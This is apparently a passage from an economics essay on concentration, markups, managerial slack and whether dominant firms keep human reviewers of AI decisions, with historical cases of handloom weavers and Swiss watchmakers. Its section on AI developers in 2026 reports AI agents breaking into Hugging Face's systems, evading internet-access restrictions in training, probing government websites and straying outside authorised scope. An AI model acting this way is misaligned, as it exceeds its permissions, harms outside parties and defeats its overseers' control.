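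Autor and colleagues wanted to explain why the labour share, the part of the value produced that workers receive as pay, had fallen. It can fall even if no firm changes the share it pays its workers. Suppose one firm pays out 70% of its value added in wages and another firm of the same size pays out 40%. Their combined labour share is 55%. If the second firm grows until it produces 80% of their combined value added, the labour share falls to 46%.

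In American manufacturing, payroll's share of value added fell by 16 percentage points over the thirty years. About 3 points came from a decline at the average surviving firm, and 13 came from business moving to surviving firms with low labour shares. This bears on the influence premise because it means wages can shrink relative to the economy even if the typical firm relies on people almost as much as before.

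Autor and colleagues explain the shift with a model in which competition gets tougher. As in Melitz's model, firms whose costs are above a cutoff have to close. If buyers compare prices more carefully, perhaps because they can do so online, the cutoff falls and the most productive firms take business from the rest. Each firm has to accept a smaller markup, which is the ratio of its price to the cost of producing one more unit. But sales move towards the firms with the largest markups, so the average markup can still rise. If productivity follows a Pareto distribution, as economists often assume, these two effects cancel exactly. The average markup rises, and the labour share falls, only if the distribution is more skewed than a Pareto.

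Productivity growth across the economy has been slow even though business was moving to the most productive firms, which is a puzzle for this explanation. Autor and colleagues suggest that the leaders may have only "modest productivity advantages" but that these now bring them many more sales, which is very close to the selection premise. They also suggest that leaders' methods may be spreading to other firms more slowly. In that case, the cost gaps between firms have grown, and a gap of a given size may have no more effect on sales than before.

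There is some evidence that concentration reflects efficiency. Researchers have found little connection between rising concentration and rising prices, and industries that became more concentrated tended to have faster growth in patents and productivity. These relationships are weak, however. In manufacturing, the correlation between growth in the top four firms' share and growth in total factor productivity was only about 0.06. In retailing, where concentration rose fastest, the link between concentration and sales per worker was not statistically significant.

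Large firms have also become more secure. Of the 500 American listed firms with the highest sales in 2000, 66% had been in the top 500 five years earlier. By 2015 the share had risen to 82%. This could be because the same firms kept winning in tough competition, or because barriers protected them. Decker and colleagues found that employment had become less responsive to productivity, which seems to contradict the idea that selection has intensified. Both may be true if the most productive firms now gain sales without hiring many people.

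### Markups and market power

In *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020) estimated that the average markup of American listed firms rose from 21% above marginal cost in 1980 to 61% in 2016. They interpreted this as a rise in market power, meaning firms' ability to keep prices above cost.

Few firms publish their marginal costs, so De Loecker and colleagues inferred the markup from how much firms spend on inputs they can easily adjust, such as materials. They divided the input's output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when a firm uses 1% more of the input, by the input's share of revenue. If the elasticity is 0.85, a firm that charges exactly its marginal cost spends 85% of its revenue on the input. A firm that spends 70% charges about 21% above marginal cost, and one that spends 53% charges about 60% above.

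The median markup did not change. The average rose because the highest markups went up sharply and firms with high markups gained market share. Overhead costs also rose, from 15% to 21% of total costs, so part of the increase in markups may have covered spending on software, research or advertising. But after De Loecker and colleagues subtracted overheads and the cost of capital, profits still rose from about 1% of sales to about 8%.

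Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) dispute the estimate in a comment also titled *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*. They found that the estimate depends on unreported restrictions that exclude 27% of the available observations. In the full sample, markups rose less until late in the period, and almost all of the rise came from finance and insurance. Without those firms, the increase was modest, as Benkard and colleagues had reported in a 2025 version. De Loecker and his co-authors have published a response, and Benkard and colleagues have written a rejoinder. In a later review, *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, De Loecker and Eeckhout still conclude that markups have risen since 1980, largely because market share has moved between firms.

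The economists Carl Shapiro and Ali Yurukoglu have a different objection, which applies even if the estimates are right. If a few firms adopt technology with high fixed costs and low marginal costs, and customers get a better deal from them, both concentration and markups should rise. They call this the "competition-in-action" hypothesis. The Sling's *A Celebration of Concentration* quotes their passage on it and objects that many dominant firms grew by acquisition, as when Google bought the advertising company DoubleClick, so their size doesn't prove that they offered customers more.

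Baker and Scott Morton, who think weak antitrust enforcement is partly to blame, say the two explanations don't exclude each other. A firm may build a large computer system because it is efficient, and the cost of matching it may then keep new firms out. Miller (2024), in *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power*, reviewed long-run studies of particular industries and concluded that technology mattered a great deal, while the studies did not point to weak enforcement. Baker and Scott Morton note that in four of the six industries, market power rose because costs fell and prices did not. They argue that with more competition, firms would often have passed some of those savings on to buyers.

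Neither side can yet measure how much each cause contributed, as Baker and Scott Morton acknowledge. Autor and colleagues' best argument against blaming antitrust policy is that concentration also rose in Europe, where authorities have acted more aggressively against large firms. This makes weak American enforcement unlikely to be the main cause, but it doesn't rule out barriers that come from the technology itself.

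### National shares and local shares

Concentration can rise nationally while it falls in the local markets where people shop. Suppose ten towns of equal size each have one independent pharmacy. The largest pharmacy business then has 10% of national sales, and each pharmacy has 100% of sales in its own town. If a chain opens a branch in every town and wins half of each town's customers, the largest firm's share of national sales rises from 10% to 50%, while the largest firm's share in each town falls from 100% to 50%.

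ITIF's *The Myth of Declining Competition* (2026), a think-tank summary of Shapiro and Yurukoglu's paper, reports that studies of narrower markets find lower or declining concentration. Baker and Scott Morton agree with Shapiro and Yurukoglu that the available evidence on concentration trends is uninformative about competition. But the pharmacy example shows why a fall in local concentration would not reassure an independent producer, since every independent pharmacist in it has lost half her sales even though customers have more choice than before.

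Concentration has also been rising for much longer than the debate about superstar firms suggests. Using American tax statistics from 1918 to 2018, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) found in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* that the largest 1% of corporations owned 70% of corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97% by the end of the period. The rise was stronger in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retailing and wholesaling after that. According to a 2021 draft by Kwon and colleagues, the rise closely followed each industry's investment in research and information technology.

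This timing is hard to explain using only events since 1980, such as online price comparison or changes in antitrust law. It fits better with large firms spreading the cost of new technology over more sales, which Baker and Scott Morton would also expect. Kwon and colleagues do not treat concentration as a measure of market power. They found that profits as a share of sales did not rise in the long run to match concentration, and increased only slightly after the 1980s.

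### What this means for a costlier producer

The same rise in a leader's share can have very different consequences for the reviewing firm. If two firms in Dixit and Stiglitz's market have a cost gap of 1.1 and the elasticity of substitution is 3.9, the median for supermarket goods, the lower-cost firm has 57% of their combined revenue. Its share could rise to 67% if buyers became more willing to switch, raising the elasticity to 8.5, or if the cost gap grew to 1.28 with no change in the buyers.

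If buyers became more willing to switch, small disadvantages matter more, and the reviewing firm has lost much of its revenue even though its costs haven't changed. If the gap grew instead, a firm that kept its disadvantage at 1.1 would be as safe as before. An economist who saw only the market shares couldn't tell which had happened.

High prices can keep a higher-cost producer in business, as in *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, so market power might even protect the reviewing firm. If its rival charged 21% above marginal cost, the reviewing firm could match that price without losing money on each sale as long as its own marginal cost was no more than 1.21 times the rival's. If the rival charged 61% above marginal cost, the limit would be 1.61 times. But the reviewing firm benefits only if it can reach customers. A dominant firm that ties insurers to long exclusive contracts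 can charge high prices and still leave its rivals with no one to sell to.

The protection would mostly go to firms that already have market power. Any human-run firms among them can afford reviewers for longer, though their owners may prefer to keep the money. The typical firm may get no protection, because its markup has not risen. A small human-run firm could face both strong competition for customers and an AI supplier that charges whatever it likes.

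### The market for AI models

The companies that build AI models and the firms that use them operate in separate markets, and concentration in one does not imply concentration in the other. For example, three companies could supply every model while ten thousand claims firms competed for insurers' business.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each had the most capable model by some measure at some point since 2023, and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed them. If customers can easily switch models, a company with a large market share has to keep improving its models to keep that share. This competition could continue indefinitely even if none of the companies' customers were human-run firms, so it isn't evidence against displacement elsewhere.

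In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) considers the future structure of this market unsettled. He builds four scenarios by varying how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who is well placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Developers and distributors of applications |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Infrastructure companies, with an opening for application developers |
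| Specialized Frontiers | Only general-purpose ones, largely | Low | Firms with proprietary data and close ties to an industry |
| Big AI | No | High | Leading AI laboratories and large technology companies |

Gahntz thinks only the Big AI scenario would justify the valuations of the leading laboratories. Suppliers of chips and computing power do well in all four scenarios, and all four carry some risk of excessive concentration, though in different parts of the industry.

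Generic AI, the scenario with the cheapest models, may be the hardest for human-run producers. Anyone could start an AI-run claims firm, and in Hotelling's model a firm with higher costs does worse against several low-cost rivals than against one. In Big AI, a laboratory with no close competitor might charge both claims firms an extra $5 per claim for its model. Their costs would rise to $16 and $15 per claim, and the ratio between them would fall from 1.1 to 1.07. The laboratory would take much of the profit, but the reviewers would put their firm at a smaller relative disadvantage.

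That advantage would disappear if the laboratory started settling claims itself. Gahntz warns that application developers risk a squeeze when large technology companies expand into their markets. The laboratory could charge the reviewing firm $5 for a model that costs 50 cents to run and then undercut the firm's prices, leaving it little chance even if its reviewers cost almost nothing.

Specialized Frontiers is more favourable to firms that have something a general model lacks. A claims firm with forty years of records on damaged fishing boats might own the best system for that kind of claim. This would protect the firm but not necessarily its reviewers, since the records would be just as useful to an AI-run company that bought the firm.

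### Markets in which firms use AI

AI could increase concentration among the firms that use it if adopting it has a large fixed cost. Suppose a system costs $1 million a year to build and maintain, and saves 20 cents per claim. A firm that handles 10 million claims a year would gain $1 million after paying for the system, while a firm that handles 1 million would lose $800,000. If a supplier instead rents out the same system for 5 cents per claim, both firms save 15 cents per claim and the large firm's advantage disappears. The fixed costs of earlier information technology may also have favoured large firms. Autor and colleagues give the example of Walmart's investment in tracking its stock, which smaller shops probably could not have afforded.

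Research so far gives some support to the idea that AI favours large firms. Tania Babina and colleagues measured American firms' investment in AI during the 2010s by how many employees had AI skills. Firms that invested more grew faster, mainly by developing new products, and the growth was concentrated among already large firms. Industries with more AI investment also became more concentrated. But this was before firms could rent a capable general-purpose model by the token, and hiring a team of specialists was a much larger fixed cost than a subscription.

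More recent adoption also leans towards larger firms. In the American census survey, the 18% of firms that used AI had 32% of employment, so the average user was about twice as large as the average non-user. If employment at AI users grew five percentage points a year faster than at other firms, their share would rise from 32% to 44% in ten years. That would be a substantial shift, but concentration need not rise much, because the gains could be spread over nearly a fifth of all firms. The shift would also be weak evidence of displacement if the AI users were mostly human-run.

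But the firms that are already ahead do not always adopt AI first, as McElheran and colleagues found in manufacturing. A smaller firm could gain on the leader by adopting early, which would lower concentration at least for a while. The leader might catch up by adopting the same system later, and its larger customer base would let it recover any redesign costs faster.

### What happens to the other firms

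A leader's large share does not show whether its smaller rivals are dying out. When the largest 1% of American corporations owned 97% of corporate assets, the other 99% were still in business with the remaining 3%. The asset figures would be the same whether the small corporations had lasted for decades, with loyal customers and steady profits, or had kept failing and being replaced by new ones.

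Autor and colleagues' results illustrate how much replacement such figures can hide. Firms with high labour shares were more likely to close, which lowered the manufacturing labour share by about 5 percentage points between 1982 and 2012. But new firms also tended to have high labour shares, and their entry raised it by about the same amount. New firms could replenish the human-run share of a market in the same way, as long as founders can still raise money and find trained staff.

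To find out whether AI-run firms are replacing human-run ones, economists would need to track the two types separately and record how many of each open, close or change type. Concentration data don't show who makes a firm's decisions, and the labour share is a poor guide to this. An investment partnership may spend little on wages even though its ten partners make every important decision, and a warehouse may spend most of its revenue on hundreds of workers even though software hires, directs and dismisses them.

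## Whether dominant firms keep human oversight

A dominant firm can afford human reviewers that a firm in a crowded market can't. Suppose a firm handles ten million claims a year, and insurers have so few alternatives that it can charge $14 a claim. Each claim costs the firm $11 to handle with reviewers and $10 without, so it makes $30 million a year with them and would make $40 million without them. At a competitive price of $10.50, it would lose $5 million a year with reviewers and make $5 million without them.

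This suggests that concentration relieves the pressure to delegate, because a dominant firm can pay for human review out of its high profits. But it won't necessarily do so. Review costs this firm's owners $10 million a year at either price, so somebody with authority has to want it enough to give up that money.

### The quiet life

The economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". Managers who face no serious rival may accept less profit in exchange for an easier job. Replacing a department of human reviewers with AI means redesigning the work, negotiating with staff and taking the blame if it goes wrong, so these managers may keep the department.

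Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, argued that economists mostly studied allocative inefficiency, where resources don't go to the uses that buyers value most, although the evidence suggested that these losses were trivial. They neglected X-inefficiency, which is waste inside a firm, such as spending $11 on something that could cost $10. According to Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, Leibenstein insisted that firms are unlikely to use their resources efficiently without strong competitive pressure. Leibenstein later listed his reasons in *This Week's Citation Classic*: employment contracts are incomplete, people have some choice over how hard they work, and firms don't maximise profit.

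He put X-inefficiency at up to 30 times allocative inefficiency. Simple arithmetic shows how the difference can get so large. Suppose a monopolist's price is 10% above the competitive level and drives away 10% of its customers. On average, those customers valued the service at 5% more than it would have cost to provide, so the allocative loss is 0.5% of what the industry would otherwise have spent. If the price is high because the monopolist's costs are 10% higher than necessary, serving the remaining customers wastes another 9%, which is 18 times the allocative loss.

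George Stigler, the most prominent critic, objected that people who work less hard are getting something they value, so economists shouldn't call it waste. Human review could be something owners value, or it could be waste. Owners who want people to decide claims are getting something for their extra dollar, and may keep paying it for years. If they pay for reviewers only because nobody has looked closely at the budget, the next consultant they hire could persuade them to stop.

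The quiet life that dominance allows can also weaken review, even if a firm keeps all its reviewers. Reviewers can approve an AI system's decisions with almost no effort, but overruling it takes work and may start an argument. A dominant firm with a large, well-paid review department would still be AI-run if the department approved everything. High profits may also make managers reluctant to interfere with an AI system's choices, as in *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*.

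### Managers shielded from takeovers

Shareholders can press a firm to cut costs even if its competitors can't. If investors value the dominant claims firm at fifteen times its annual profit, it is worth $450 million with reviewers and $600 million without them. A buyer could pay $500 million for it, dismiss the reviewers and gain $100 million. Managers who want to keep the reviewers and their own jobs need some protection from such a takeover.

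Between 1985 and 1991, thirty American states passed laws that seemed to offer this protection. A business combination law stops a hostile buyer from merging with the company or selling its assets for three to five years, unless the board agreed before the buyer acquired a large stake. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to study how managers behave when they have less to fear from shareholders. They linked census records of manufacturing plants to the accounts of about 1,000 companies from 1976 to 1995.

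Each law covered companies incorporated in the state, wherever their plants were. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, a New York plant owned by a Delaware company gained protection, but a nearby plant owned by a California company did not. Both plants faced the same local economy, so if they diverged after 1988, the law was a plausible cause.

Production workers' wages rose by about 1% in the protected plants, and wages in the companies' offices rose by about 4%. The number of office staff grew by roughly 10%. The annual chance that a company closed or sold an old plant fell by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 9%. Companies also became less likely to build or buy a new plant, and their overall size did not change. Protected plants fell by a little over one percentile in their industry's productivity ranking. Their return on capital fell by 0.8 percentage points from an average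 of 21%, although this estimate fell almost to zero when Bertrand and Mullainathan let plants of different sizes follow different trends.

These managers avoided difficult decisions and spent money on the people around them rather than trying to expand their firms, which is roughly what the hopeful view requires. But higher pay and more office staff don't show that employees had any more say in what the company did.

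The laws weakened pressure from shareholders but not from competitors. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, studied both kinds of pressure by applying the same method to 10,960 companies in industries with different levels of concentration. After the laws passed, return on assets fell by 1.5 percentage points in the most concentrated fifth of industries, but by only 0.1 points in the least concentrated fifth. The average return across the whole sample was 7.4%. Wages and overheads rose only in the less competitive industries. Giroud and Mueller got similar results when they measured competition by profit margins or imports instead of concentration.

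If these results are right, managers need protection from both competitors and shareholders before they can spend much on things that owners don't want. A dominant claims firm whose shareholders watch costs closely might therefore dismiss its reviewers almost as soon as a firm with many rivals would. If a founder controlled most of the votes, the same firm could keep its reviewers for as long as the founder liked.

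There is serious doubt about whether the laws protected anyone. Bertrand and Mullainathan themselves cite one study that found 48% less growth in takeover attempts in states with such laws, and another that found little effect. Catan and Kahan, in *The Law and Finance of Antitakeover Statutes*, argue that most companies already had a stronger defence in the poison pill, which lets a board dilute a hostile buyer's stake by issuing rights to all the other shareholders. They also found that studies of the laws had recorded some dates and companies wrongly, and that several published results did not hold up when examined more closely.

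Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, accept part of this criticism. They found that the results change a good deal once researchers account for court decisions and companies' existing defences. But they argue that the laws could still have added some protection, because using a poison pill has drawbacks for managers. They still found effects on several outcomes.

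Baker (2023), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, re-examined their estimates with newer statistical methods. Because states passed their laws in different years, the usual method partly compares newly protected companies with ones protected earlier, whose results may still be changing because of their own state's law. After correcting for this, Baker found little evidence of any material effect. *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions* (Baker, 2025), a later version of the paper, reaches the same conclusion.

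This criticism also applies to Giroud and Mueller, who relied on the same laws. But if the laws gave managers no extra protection, the studies can't show what managers do with slack, and the quiet life could still be real. Bloom and Van Reenen's survey, which did not depend on these laws, found that very poor management was more common where competition was weak.

### Evenly matched rivals and innovation

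Handing decisions to AI is an innovation for the firm that does it, so research on competition and innovation may show where firms are most tempted to do so. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) studied 311 London-listed companies in 17 industries, using data from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. They treated an industry as more competitive when its profits, after subtracting the cost of capital, were smaller relative to sales.

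Patenting followed an inverted U, rising with competition until profits were about 5% of sales and then falling. An industry with a 10% margin would produce an estimated 37% fewer patents than one at the peak, and an industry with no margin would produce an estimated 44% fewer.

Innovation can also change how competitive an industry is, for example if a successful inventor drives out its rivals. Aghion and colleagues therefore used changes in competition caused by government policy, including the Thatcher privatisations, the European single market and rulings by the British competition authority, and found that the curve hardly changed.

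They explain it by what a firm gains from innovating, which is its profit afterward minus its profit before. Suppose two equally advanced firms each earn $40 million under mild competition, and either could earn $60 million by pulling ahead, a gain of $20 million. If fierce competition cuts their profits to $5 million each but the firm that pulls ahead would still earn $50 million, the gain rises to $45 million, so competition encourages them to innovate. A firm that has fallen behind and earns nothing would gain $40 million by catching up under mild competition, but only $5 million under fierce competition. As competition gets tougher, more industries contain a leader and a laggard instead of two equals, and the laggards' weaker incentive to innovate begins to outweigh the equal firms' stronger one.

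If delegation works like this, evenly matched claims firms would drop human review soonest, and firms with comfortable margins would feel less urgency. That partly supports the hopeful view that dominant firms would keep human review. But an industry can have comfortable margins without a dominant firm. Patents also record inventions, whereas a claims firm can replace its reviewers by buying a system that somebody else invented, and any patent it files might be for a tool that helps its reviewers work better.

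The curve rests on only 354 observations, each covering one industry in one year. When Aghion and colleagues used research spending instead of patents, they again found an inverted U, but the estimates in that smaller sample were not statistically significant. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, by Griffith and Van Reenen, reviews the large literature that followed. In one of several challenges, Aamir Rafique Hashmi repeated the exercise for American manufacturers in 2013 and found a mildly negative relationship. He suggested that British firms may have been more evenly matched than American ones, which would reconcile his result with the theory. It would also mean that the British curve is a poor guide to other countries.

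### Reasons to delegate without a rival

A dominant firm may gain more from dropping review than firms in a competitive market do. If many claims firms dismiss their reviewers, competition lowers the price by about a dollar and leaves their owners with roughly the same profit as before. The dominant firm gains at least $10 million a year, even if it then chooses to cut its price. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, a single firm with no rivals also automates 35% of its tasks. Competition can force an unwilling firm to delegate, but isn't needed to make a firm delegate if it cares only about profit.

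Firms that haven't entered the market can exert pressure too. If newcomers can enter and leave a market at little cost, which economists call a contestable market, even a monopolist has to keep its price close to what a newcomer would charge. Suppose an AI-run newcomer would spend $10 per claim, plus $30 million a year on licences, sales staff and connections to insurers' computers. If it could win all ten million claims, it would make money at any price above $13. The dominant firm could keep its reviewers, charge just under $13 to keep the newcomer out, and still earn almost $2 a claim.

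If renting a ready-made AI system reduced those yearly costs to $5 million, the highest safe price would be $10.50, and the dominant firm would lose money if it kept its reviewers. In this example, it can afford review only while entry costs more than $10 million a year, or $1 per claim. The calculation assumes that insurers switch quickly and that the newcomer doesn't expect a price war, so real incumbents probably have more protection than this. But cheap AI would reduce that protection without making the market look any less concentrated.

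A dominant firm that keeps people in charge may keep very few of them. If one company settles every insurance claim in a country and twelve directors decide its rules, it is still a human-run producer. But millions of policyholders could have less influence than they had when fifty firms competed for insurers' business and an insurer could take its claims elsewhere if a customer was treated badly.

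The firm can also use its slack to gain political influence. Simmons (2023) describes a model of this by Steven Callander, Dana Foarta and Takuo Sugaya of Stanford, in which a leading firm can stay ahead by investing in research or by lobbying for protection. The more it has of one, the less it needs the other. The regulator is partly self-interested and benefits from the firm's profits, so it tends to shield the leader from competitors. Foarta describes a cycle in which market power leads to political power, which leads back to market power.

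The interests of the firm and the regulator diverge if the firm becomes so advanced that it no longer needs protection. The regulator would then lose its leverage, so it lets in more competition before that happens to hold the firm back. The firm foresees this and stops innovating just short of that point. In the model, the result is less efficient and less innovative than an unregulated monopoly. Sugaya cites AT&T, which government regulation effectively protected as a monopoly from 1913 until its break-up in 1984.

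The model doesn't include human oversight, but political protection could help or harm such oversight. A dominant firm that employs human reviewers might lobby for a law requiring them, because it would keep out cheaper AI-run rivals. A dominant AI-run firm would lobby against the same law. In both cases the rule would depend on the firm's interests and could change with them.

### AI developers in 2026

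The leading AI developers make a similar choice when they decide whether to stop work that may be unsafe. Stopping costs money and delays their work, so on the hopeful view, developers with a comfortable lead will stop more readily than developers with close rivals.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage the risks of more powerful models. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, the leader likewise takes more precautions the further ahead it is.

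The change is good evidence that Anthropic thinks it would lose too much by pausing when rivals are close. It doesn't show that Anthropic would pause if it were far ahead, because a company can write a condition that it never expects to meet. A technical lead is also different from slack, since a developer could be a year ahead and losing money, or level with its rivals and very profitable.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to letting in the evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion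 to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026).

Both companies were willing to accept evaluators, probably a small burden, without waiting for an industry-wide agreement. They left the larger burden, slowing down, to coordination. One would expect this if competition stops each of them from slowing down alone and an agreement would give all of them some of the slack that a dominant firm has. But executives can also call for coordination because it sounds responsible or because a slower race would suit whoever is ahead. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

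Anthropic was meanwhile delegating more of its own work to AI. Five days after Amodei's essay, it said that its Claude models led 26% of the work of building their successors, up from under 1% in February (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, September 2026). People still supervised this work, so it doesn't make Anthropic an AI-run producer, but supervision gets harder to do well as the amount of work grows.

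OpenAI's behaviour is the best evidence against the view that competition prevents close rivals from stopping. In July, agents running on its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

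OpenAI stopped again in late September, pausing training and other work with its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that had evaded restrictions on its internet access during training (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). The Associated Press linked it instead to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, September 2026). OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

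OpenAI had no comfortable lead at the time. Its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a capability index in early September, according to *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (September 2026). Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September. OpenAI stopped anyway, so strong competition doesn't always rule out an expensive precaution.

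OpenAI may have had little choice, however. A model that acts outside its instructions is hard to sell, and a company whose agents have broken into another firm must consider the legal and regulatory consequences. A US senator had already opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026). As with the airlines, customers and the authorities can make a precaution worthwhile. We therefore can't tell from these pauses whether OpenAI would stop over a risk that nobody outside the company had noticed.

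OpenAI may also have had slack from investors rather than from market power. Reuters reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (September 2026) that the company was seeking at least $30 billion. A company that can raise that much can survive a few weeks without training. But investors who buy in at a $1.4 trillion valuation expect it to remain among the leading developers, and may be less patient with a year-long pause.

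## Craft and small producers after mass production

Small producers have sometimes outlasted much cheaper rivals without earning a dominant firm's profits. The best-documented cases are craftspeople who kept using an older method after factories mechanised their trade. These cases show what kept a costlier method going, how long it lasted and what the craftspeople earned. They aren't direct evidence about AI-run producers, because people owned and ran the factories.

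### Cotton weavers and the power loom

In the 1780s British spinning mills began producing cheap cotton yarn faster than the country's weavers could use it. Most weavers worked on handlooms in their cottages, for merchants who supplied the yarn and paid by the piece. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017) gives these figures for the weavers and the machines that replaced them.

| Year | Cotton cloth woven by hand | Handloom weavers | Power looms |
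|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 100% | 184,000 | Hundreds |
| 1820 | 90% | 240,000 | About 14,000 |
| 1832 | 45% | 227,000 | About 100,000 |
| 1835 | 29% | 188,000 | About 109,000 |
| 1845 | 5% | 60,000 | About 225,000 |
| 1860 | 0% | 10,000 | About 400,000 |

From 1820 to 1845 the ratio of hand-woven to power-woven cloth fell by a fairly steady rate of about 18% a year, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.2. At that rate the hand-woven share drops from 90% to 10% in about 22 years. Allen estimated some of the output from the number of weavers, so the steadiness may be partly an artefact. Employment held up longer. By 1832 the hand weavers' share had halved from its 1820 level, but their number had fallen by only 5% because the market had nearly doubled.

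Hand weavers stayed in the trade by accepting less money. Weekly pay fell from as much as 23 shillings around 1800 to between 5 and 8 shillings in 1826, according to the Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’*. Spartacus Educational's *Handloom Weavers* puts the average below 9 shillings as early as 1817. By the middle of the century, a building labourer in Lancashire earned three to four times as much as a hand weaver.

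Allen's cost estimates show how low pay kept the handloom competitive. At the prices of 1800–17, a standard piece of hand-woven cloth sold for 300 pence. A power loom making 70 shuttle passes a minute, a speed mills reached by about 1820, could produce the same piece for about 245 pence. A hand weaver could match that if he earned 70% of a building labourer's wage, about half of what weavers had averaged in their best years. But power looms kept getting faster, and by 1860 they averaged 200 passes a minute.

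Linen weavers in Ulster kept working by hand longer because their wages were even lower. The power looms that had replaced hand weaving in cotton needed only minor changes to weave linen, yet in the 1840s Irish weavers still wove it by hand for about a shilling a day. Death and emigration during the Famine then made labour scarce. Wages rose in the 1850s, and mill owners began to install power looms.

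Hand weavers also kept working on fancy cloth, which machines wove badly. In 1840, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, people still doubted that a machine could ever weave fabrics that sold in small quantities or changed quickly with fashion. Hand weavers kept some of the cheapest cloth too, because their pay was so low that a machine saved the employer little. In cotton, this protection had largely gone by 1860.

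Some employers of hand weavers did better than the weavers. Preston History's *Social and Political Leadership in Preston 1820-60* reports that small manufacturers who put work out to hand weavers, often from just an office or a warehouse, survived into the 1850s. According to Cotton Town, mills with power looms also gave hand weavers work but laid them off first when trade was bad. A count of surviving firms would have missed most of the weavers' losses.

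The handloom weavers in distress in 1840 were mainly those who worked at home. Those who worked in factory sheds "had little to complain of", according to *The Industrial Revolution*. They kept the handloom and a tolerable wage, but lost much of their say over how they worked. The factory owner set their hours and pace, whereas a cottage weaver could take Monday off, as many did.

### Swiss watches after quartz

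Swiss watchmakers lost most of their volume to cheaper rivals and later regained their lead in value. Quartz watches, which keep time with a battery and a vibrating crystal, reached the market in 1969. They were more accurate than mechanical watches, and their price fell by a factor of 100 in the 1970s. Swiss output fell from 96 million watches in 1974 to 45 million in 1983, and employment fell from 89,000 in 1970 to 33,000 in 1985, according to Commoncog's *How Swatch Saved the Swiss Watch Industry, But Not From Quartz*.

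Quartz was one of several causes. The historian Donzé points out that Japanese firms began their expansion with mass-produced mechanical watches. Watches by SJX's *State of the Industry* (2026) adds that Swiss watches became more expensive abroad because the Swiss franc rose sharply after the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates collapsed in 1971.

In *Mechanisms of Technology Re-Emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field*, Raffaelli (2013) reports that Switzerland's share of world watch exports by value fell from 55% to about 30% in a decade but was back at 55% in 2008. His figures for 2008 show that the recovery came from high prices.

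| Watches made in 2008 | Number | Average export price |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss mechanical | 4.3 million | $2,612 |
| Swiss quartz | 21.8 million | $211 |
| Hong Kong | 425.8 million | $11 |
| Mainland China | 550.3 million | $2 |

Mechanical watches earned over 70% of Swiss watchmakers' revenue, although they were only about a sixth of the watches made in Switzerland and 0.4% of those made worldwide. The number of Swiss watches has kept falling, with exports down to 14.6 million in 2025, but those exports were worth 24.4 billion francs, or almost 1,700 francs per watch, according to the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Swiss watch exports in 2025*.

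To explain the revival, Raffaelli coded 700 Swiss watch advertisements from 1970 to 2008 and interviewed 115 people connected with the trade. Mentions of a mechanical movement appeared in 44% of advertisements before 1983, fell to 8% in 1984, and rose to 78% by 2006. The year the company was founded appeared in 5% of advertisements before 1983 and 28% after 1990. He argues that watchmakers recovered by giving an obsolete product a new meaning, as a luxury and an heirloom instead of a precise instrument.

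The advertisements fit this account, but they can't show whether the new message created the demand or followed it. Watchmakers also needed money to rebuild, and some of it came from quartz, the rival technology. The Swatch, a plastic quartz watch launched in 1983, cost 80% less to make than a typical mechanical watch. Its success restored the industry's finances and confidence before mechanical watches came back.

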